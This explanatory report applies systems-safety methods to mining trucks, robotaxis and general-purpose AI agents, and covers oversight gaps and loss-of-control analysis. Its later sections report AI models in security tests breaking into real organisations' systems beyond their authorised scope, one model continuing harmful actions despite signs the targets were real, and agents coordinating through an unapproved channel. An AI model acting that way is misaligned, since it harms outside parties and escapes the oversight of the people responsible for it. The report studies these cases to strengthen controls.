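| International Safety Management Code | Yes | No | Yes | The shipping company |

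### Who has to analyse the interactions?

None of the laws above requires STPA, FRAM or any other systems-theoretic method, but some require a developer to consider particular interactions. Regulation 185 covers those between the vehicle and its user, SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse, and EASA's proposals cover the human role. IEC 63187-1 would go furthest, since it extends to the organisations that buy, operate and maintain a system, but it is a draft and applies to one sector.

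A larger group of standards and regulations allows such an analysis but does not require it. The EU's vehicle regulation names STPA as one option. MIT's list includes standards or guidance for medical devices, nuclear plants and cybersecurity, but standards that mention STPA often only permit its use. J3307 is compulsory only when someone with authority over the project requires it.

Other documents leave out the wider work system. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 concentrate on the vehicle, and the first version of ED-324 will concentrate on the trained model. Federal vehicle standards in the United States cover product performance. A developer could comply with any of these without considering who releases the roads.

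There is a good case against closing this gap by making STPA compulsory. Comparisons between methods are too few, and their results too mixed, to justify requiring one method in every industry. Methods also change, and a law that copied the *STPA Handbook* in 2018 would have fixed step 4 in a form that one of the handbook's authors has since replaced. There may also be too few experienced facilitators for every manufacturer, and compulsory analyses by people who don't understand the method would produce a lot of paperwork but probably do little to improve safety.

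Leaving the choice of method entirely open also has drawbacks. Companies will tend to use the method they already know, often one that looks for failures, and an authority that receives three different kinds of analysis will struggle to tell which is weakest.

A regulator could instead leave the choice of method open but require the applicant to identify every command or message between the machine and the people who operate, maintain, supervise or make way for it, and to show what happens if that message is missing, wrong or late. The applicant could use STPA, FRAM, EAST Broken Links or a careful HAZOP. An assessor at the mine would then have grounds to ask who tells the road-map editor that the signs are up, and to refuse approval until somebody could answer.

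## How is assurance kept valid after deployment?

An approval covers the mine as it was when the team analysed it. A year later, the trucks may have a retrained detector, the pit may have a steeper ramp, and the same number of control room staff may be supervising 60 trucks instead of 40. Burton and McDermid (2023) point out in *Closing the gaps* that a safety argument can become invalid as the system, its surroundings and the public's view of acceptable risk change.

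People also adapt. Cart drivers who have never seen a truck fail to stop may start leaving it less room, which is a small example of Rasmussen's migration. A software update has a date and a version number, so someone can ask for a new analysis, but it is harder to identify when a controller began supervising too many trucks.

### Turning assumptions into warning signs

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes monitoring the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. It defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. The idea comes from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. Leveson prefers it to collecting general statistics and hoping that some prove useful. NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month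 just before the loss of *Columbia*, and none helped to predict the accident.

An STPA contains many assumptions of this kind, in its control structure, its loss scenarios and the safeguards that follow from them. Leveson and Thomas take examples from TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. Its designers assumed that traffic might reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 but would not exceed that for the next 20 years. They also assumed that pilots would obey TCAS even when an air traffic controller contradicted it. One of the two airlines whose aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 had long failed to train its pilots to do that. The control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not kept to this at night. Anyone who checked the training syllabus or the night roster could have found these problems.

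Designers can protect an assumption in several ways. A "shaping action" helps keep it true, as when the mine's software blocks the release of an unconfirmed road. A "hedging action" prepares for its failure, as when a truck slows down because a tracker shows a vehicle the detector has missed. A "signpost" is a future event, such as the arrival of autonomous water carts, that designers choose in advance to trigger checks of particular assumptions. Other assumptions need routine checks. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording, for each indicator, the assumption behind it, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if the assumption is false.

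Here are two indicators for the mine, with invented thresholds:

| | Junction signs | Wet roads |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Every released junction has signs and markings | Water carts never leave a road too wet for a truck to decelerate at 1 metre per second squared |
| Measurement | A surveyor visits 20 random junctions each week | Trucks log their deceleration whenever their wheels begin to slip |
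| Threshold | One junction without signs | One reading below 1.2 metres per second squared |
| Who acts | The mine manager withdraws the road and orders a check of all recent releases | The control room lowers the speed limit at once, and the watering supervisor changes the spraying |

If a tenth of the sign crew's confirmations were false, a survey of 20 junctions would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. The second indicator counts only braking with wheel slip, because a truck that brakes gently on a dry road also decelerates slowly. Its threshold is above the assumed minimum, so staff can act before the assumption fails.

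Who responds to a warning matters because people under pressure may explain it away or disable it. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool was switched off and the temperature alarm's threshold was raised to match, which removed the early warning of a temperature rise. Leveson and Thomas therefore suggest agreeing on the response in advance, and perhaps having people outside the project do the monitoring.

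A team also has to decide which assumptions to monitor. Leveson would ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail. This prevents a team from using a made-up probability to dismiss a danger, but almost any assumption about human behaviour could plausibly fail, so the list could be long. She replies that good design can enforce many assumptions and that signposts reduce the number of checks. A team with several hundred assumptions left would probably still have to guess which were most likely to fail. Her examples also rely on hindsight, since they show that warning signs existed before accidents but not that an indicator programme would have distinguished them from false alarms.

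### Safety performance indicators and planned changes

UL 4600, the standard for judging whether a safety case is complete, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false or at least doubtful, and the developer has to correct the system or the argument. Total distance driven is not an SPI by itself, because no value of it would contradict a claim. SPIs can count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, or give earlier warning by counting problems such as missed detections or overdue inspections.

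One claim in the mine's case was that the detector misses fewer than 1 vehicle in 1,000 at 30 metres. Suppose vehicle trackers let the mine check 600 encounters a week. If the detector misses exactly 1 in 1,000, a threshold of three misses in a week will cause about one false alarm a year. If the miss rate triples, the mine will need almost four weeks on average to notice. With a threshold of one miss, the mine would notice the change sooner but would have an alarm in nearly half of all normal weeks. The indicator covers only vehicles with trackers.

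The mine should check a planned change before it takes effect, a practice engineers call change management. The team uses the links in its STPA to find the assumptions that the change affects, repeats that part of the analysis and the relevant tests, and tries the change on a few trucks first. For a retrained detector, this usually means repeating the 3,000 staged encounters. For a larger fleet, it means checking how long a stopped truck would wait for help on a bad night. Many companies have a procedure for software updates but may treat an order for 20 more trucks as an ordinary purchase and skip this check.

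### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact and began its normal response, which was to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

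In this control loop, the software commands the wheels, and the sensors provide feedback about the collision. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, but it is an unsafe control action when somebody is under the car. The design relied on the assumption that the software could distinguish between these two cases.

Counting injuries would not have exposed this flaw in time. When Cruise recalled its software that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, but its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million. Comparing the software's classification of every minor bump with the video would have been a more useful indicator. A single serious error could have led Cruise to keep its cars stationary after any contact until a person had looked. It is unclear whether earlier bumps included such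 an error, but an analyst could have asked when pulling over would be unsafe without waiting for an error to occur.

A second control loop connected Cruise with its regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controlled Cruise through permits but relied on the company for much of its information. Cruise staff met officials the day after the crash and played them video of it, but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to rely on the video to disclose the dragging, and that connection problems had disrupted the video in some meetings. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000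 fine.

The assumption that a company would volunteer the worst fact about its own crash proved false. Regulators could test that assumption by requesting the full recordings of a few minor crashes each year and comparing them with the company's reports. Any important omission would be a reason to check the company's other crash reports.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

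In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of them. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

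The first lights went out at about noon, but Waymo noticed no significant problems until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. It suspended its service at about 5:55. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14, delaying it by 40 minutes. It also reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold.

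| Controller | Command | Feedback needed | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's software | Cross the junction or wait | Confirmation from a remote worker | Confirmation came late, so the car stayed in the road |
| Remote worker | Confirm that the car can go | The car's request and view of the junction | Too many requests arrived at once |
| Waymo's managers | Suspend service, park cars | The number of cars waiting | Service continued for almost an hour after the surge began |
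| Emergency dispatcher | Ask Waymo to move a car | An answer on the hotline | The dispatcher was on hold |

The assumption that remote workers could answer promptly even if many cars asked at once had failed. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. A hypothetical example shows why scale matters. Suppose 20 remote workers can answer a total of 40 requests a minute, and each moving car sends a request every 12.5 minutes on average. A fleet of 400 cars sends 32 requests a minute, and the workers keep up. A fleet of 800 would send 64 if all were moving, so a queue builds until about 300 cars are stopped, each for about 7.5 minutes. The queue then stops growing because the other 500 cars send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the workers can answer.

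The hotline was meant to help when a car got stuck, but the original problem affected it too. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a hearing account from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. An alert at 5 p.m. would have come only 14 minutes before the ambulance set out. Suspending the service also took time to help, since the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. A signpost tied to fleet size could have given a much earlier warning by making Waymo test its remote staff against a citywide power cut before adding more cars. So could an indicator of how quickly the hotline answered. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025, during another emergency activation, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on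 five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional power cut so they don't need to ask for confirmation at dark signals. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check. The new assumption is that the software can judge a dark junction alone, and this needs its own indicator, such as how often a car enters a dark junction when another vehicle has priority.

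### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo had warnings of a different problem in spring 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that its cars in Phoenix responded incorrectly to freeway construction closures once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving there. On 18 May, seven cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems (NHTSA, 2026).

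The service later resumed, but on 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the incident involved no collisions or injuries. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every other market too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

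In this loop, a road crew uses signs and cones to tell traffic where it may go, and the car has to detect and obey them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for failures to do so: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In Thomas's scenario procedure, the first is a problem with feedback and the second with the controller's behaviour. A detector that recognised every cone would fix only the first. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so an up-to-date list of closures could give the cars a second source of information.

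These entries were good leading indicators because they revealed a broken assumption before anyone was hurt, but the response was too narrow. It restricted freeway driving only in Phoenix, which would have been enough if the cause had been local, but the same problem appeared in the Bay Area 29 days later. The response to even one entry could have covered every city where cars used the same software. The November incident suggests that the fix also needed testing, and a few weeks without an entry would have been weak evidence that it worked. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 closures without an entry to show that cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000.

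### Assumptions that nobody recorded

Indicators monitor only the assumptions that somebody has written down. Waymo's new alert, for example, responds to requests about dark traffic signals, so it would not help when traffic keeps cars from reaching a charger. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

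Leveson and Thomas recommend investigating any harm that the indicators did not signal, to find out whether somebody skipped a check or nobody had identified the assumption. This improves the list, but only after harm has occurred. If the mine's team had never thought about junction signs, no surveyor would be checking them, and every indicator could be normal when a truck turned towards the water cart.

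## Can the methods be applied to general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a company's databases. Unlike a haul truck or a robotaxi, it has no fixed job, and it uses these tools over many steps to carry out whatever task someone types in. AI developers use such agents to write their own software.

This makes the first steps of an analysis harder. The mine's team could list its roads, slopes and weather, but nobody can list every task that a company's staff might give an agent, so the agent has no clear operational design domain. The controlled process is also different. People can measure whether a truck is too close to a water cart, but an agent changes code, access rights and decisions, and a harmful change may look like an ordinary one and do damage weeks later. The agent may also write some of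 the code that tests and monitors its own work.

Some hazards are still easy to state. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an STPA of an agent's workflow, derives safety requirements, and turns them into rules that software can enforce on data flows and the order of tool calls. For example, a rule might forbid an agent that has opened a private file from posting to a public website. This approach suits preventing losses such as leaked data, because the software can block a step without anyone knowing why the agent tried to take it. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a process of this kind and notes that there is not yet a deployed system for enforcing the rules, nor any trials in real workflows.

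Other researchers have used STPA to study loss of control, which usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts about AI for each part of a control loop and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. They analyzed only one simple loop, which excluded groups of agents and systems that modify their own training.

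### Three methods applied to an imagined AI developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci and colleagues apply STECA, STPA and FRAM to a generic company whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They list six losses but concentrate on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

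No AI developer publishes a single document on how its controls fit together, so the team wrote one for an imagined company. They drew mainly on safety frameworks, risk reports and model documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, and the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. They saved operational research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts for a second pass, when they judged whether the evidence supported each requirement, contradicted it or left it open. The imagined company is fairly careful, with access controls, automated monitors, human code review, channels for reporting problems, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code.

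STECA, which looks for gaps and overlaps in an early concept, produced a control structure with 15 controllers and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, and the gaps there mostly concern capacity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. They contain much less about who sets policy. The team found three patterns:

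- Some actions have no named owner. The documents do not identify who maintains the policy on what the agent may access, who assesses catastrophic risk and writes the summaries that California requires, who can pause or restrict a model in use, or who reports incidents to the regulator.
- Some rules have no named author. The documents describe four mechanisms that enforce limits (access control, lists of permitted commands, automatic security tests and sandboxes), but not who writes and updates the limits.
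- A senior safety officer can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the documents name nobody with a matching power to cut that use back.

The last pattern is overstated, because in another row of the team's table the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents do not name anyone who can pause a model already in use, but that gap is part of the first pattern.

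Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the published record, and a company may have someone doing each of these jobs without saying so. But assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter are legal duties in California, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who performs them.

The STPA uses a much simpler structure, in which an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent act on the company's code. It lists eight hazards and sorts about 250 loss scenarios into 35 types. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The warning might sit in a queue, or the oversight team might see it promptly and then wait for approval to act. If the agent works for six hours and somebody reviews the session half an hour after it ends, a harmful change made in the first ten minutes goes unseen for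 more than six hours. The STPA's constraint is that oversight must detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can complete it. If oversight can't do this, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

A strict facilitator would object to some entries. The analysis treats stopping an agent that is working normally as unsafe, and links this to the hazard that safeguards do not match the model's abilities. Stopping such an agent wastes work but does not cause that mismatch. The mine's list of hazards included idle trucks, and a similar entry here would have given these unsafe control actions a hazard to link to. The diagram also shows the oversight team as a single box, so the STPA could not find the gaps in policy-making that STECA had found.

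FRAM added ways in which controls that work as designed could weaken through ordinary use:

- One set of policies governs the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions and drop alerts that seem useless, and all the controls loosen together.
- The company switches to a new model overnight, but its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
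- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of a change before or alongside the change itself, and tend to confirm the explanation.

The first pattern is Rasmussen's migration in an office setting. Suppose three independent checks each miss one bad change in ten, so one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate doubles, eight in 1,000 get through.

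The team had to drop FRAM's default assumption that technology hardly varies, a change Hollnagel allows. A larger problem is that FRAM is meant to describe work as people actually do it, but the team had only documents about how it is supposed to be done. They have not confirmed that any of the patterns occurs in a real company. They did discard two other patterns, one because the company's controls made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

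Carlucci and colleagues call their results "one defensible application of each method" and expect other analysts to draw different control structures. That caution is justified, because practitioners often disagreed about the Tempe crash even when they had ready-made diagrams. The team also declined to rank the findings, because that would require data that only developers have. They say that tests of the model alone would not have revealed these problems, which is surely right, since no such test can show who has the authority to pause a model. But model tests are a weak baseline for judging the methods. An ordinary auditor with an organisation chart might also have asked who has that authority, and the team ruled out HAZOP and fault trees on principle without trying them.

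### Security tests that reached real systems

The study drew its system boundary around the developer. In a series of incidents that became known in 2026, one of the main controllers was outside that boundary.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Another company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

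| Controller | What it controlled | False belief | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | The instructions, and whether to start or stop a run | The environment had no internet access | A check of the connections before each run, and live monitoring |
| Irregular | The environment and its fictional companies | One invented name belonged to no real company | A fresh check of names before each run, and logs that made real targets stand out |
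| The model | The commands it sent from the test machine | The systems it reached were part of the exercise | A statement of which systems were in scope |

An STPA of these tests might have included the unsafe control action "Anthropic starts a run while the environment has a route to the internet". Both companies refer to misunderstandings about the setup, so each may have assumed that the other had blocked that route.

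Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the logs did not reveal the problem. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and logs of simulated attacks are normally full of suspicious activity. Sampling would not have helped much, because the four incidents involved only seven runs, and a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of all runs would have had about a 7 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the seven. But a tester can determine before a run starts whether a machine can reach an outside address.

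In July Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour mainly to the false belief. Two months later it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, still took harmful actions when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

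Under Thomas's scenario procedure, the explanation for Mythos 5 therefore shifts from feedback towards the controller's behaviour. Clearer information about what was in scope might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but it would be a less dependable safeguard for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, define what is in scope and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), since an instruction still applies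 when a configuration mistake makes the claim false.

These fixes are much like the requirements an STPA would produce, but Anthropic reached them through an ordinary incident review, after the event.

### Safe models and safe systems

The incidents involved both a model that carried on when it should have stopped and an environment that somebody had left open. Different communities usually study these two problems. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on general-purpose models "upstream" safety and work on systems in use "downstream" safety.

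| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A general-purpose model | A product in a particular setting |
| Where people look for risk | Dangerous capabilities, such as automating cyber-attacks | Hazards in that setting, and their causes |
| Main evidence | Benchmarks, and experts trying to make the model misbehave | Causal analysis, tests and a safety case |
| Main controls | Further training, filters on use | Backups, varied designs, very reliable critical parts |
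| Changes | Frequent | Slower, with most scrutiny before deployment |

The two communities are used to very different failure rates. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards may have success rates in the tens of per cent, while a conventional safety target might be one unsafe failure in a million hours. The model's connections to other systems determine whether the first figure is alarming, but upstream frameworks largely leave them out.

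McDermid and colleagues think that downstream engineers and upstream researchers could use each other's results. The engineers look for common causes of failure, so they would ask whether an AI that checks another AI has the same blind spots because both learned from the same data. The researchers know typical weaknesses of models, which could become prompts for a hazard analysis, like HAZOP's guide words. For example, the bias Anthropic found in its models' reasoning could become the prompt "the agent explains away evidence that it is out of scope". McDermid and colleagues present this link as a research problem, and nobody has yet shown that such prompts work.

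Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, put more weight on the system. They argue that good benchmark scores and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) are properties of a component, and are necessary but not enough to establish safety. Anthropic's replications of the tests support this. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of simulated runs, and two newer models in about 30 per cent. That is a large improvement, but testers should not rely on the newer models to stay out of real systems when cutting the internet connection would keep them out. However, cutting the connection works only for tasks that don't need the internet, and many of the jobs that companies give agents need it.

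### Adaptation, short records and limited access

STPA and FRAM were developed for machines that do not look for ways past their controls. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not fit an agent that adapts its behaviour to the checks on it, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. STPA is somewhat better suited, because an analyst can concentrate on the safeguards, as the Air Force team did with its neural networks. But it is harder to keep those safeguards independent of an agent that writes part of the company's code.

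A control structure also shows only the channels that somebody knows about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had approved. An analyst working from the design would have had no reason to draw an arrow between the agents. Red teams, which try to make a system misbehave, are therefore a necessary supplement, and anything unexpected they find should be added to the diagram.

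The short operating history of AI agents is less of a problem for STPA than for methods that need failure rates. Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative modelling partly because no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no past rate to use. But without a history, it is hard to rank an STPA's results or check its predictions. Even a fairly long record can mislead. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that led to real intrusions, about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a tester who ran 10,000 tests would have had a 65 per cent chance of seeing none. But four of the six came from one scenario, so a tester who never used that scenario would have been even less likely to see one. As with the haul truck's retrained detector, an old model's record may also be weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

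Outsiders' analysis is also limited because they can study only what a company shows them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used unpublished material to review part of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could draw only on the company's internal August report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing.

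Access has since improved. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers can now use internal systems much as staff do. With such access, an analyst could find out who can actually pause a model and how long it takes. But this arrangement is with one company, and reviewers elsewhere may have to rely on a company's own account, as officials relied on Cruise to tell them about its crash.

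### What laws and company frameworks ask for

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Developers must also summarise the risk from internal use every quarter, report safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if a threat is imminent) and protect whistleblowers. The EU's code of practice asks developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires an STPA, a FRAM model or a control structure. According to Carlucci and colleagues, neither defines loss of control fully enough for regulators to oversee it consistently.

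AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them. In 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but described no systematic method. Good experts may find many hazards in a workshop, but an outsider cannot tell which controllers they considered.

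Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring regular figures on how controls are working, such as the share of agent activity covered by monitors, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of agent-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. These figures would be leading indicators of the drift that FRAM suggested. Because some details could help an attacker, they propose publishing only totals or redacted figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

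Figures for a company's internal coding agents would not have revealed the open connection in Irregular's test environment. To expose such a connection, a regulator would have to require developers to include contractors in the analysis and to name the person who checks, before each run, that the environment is sealed.
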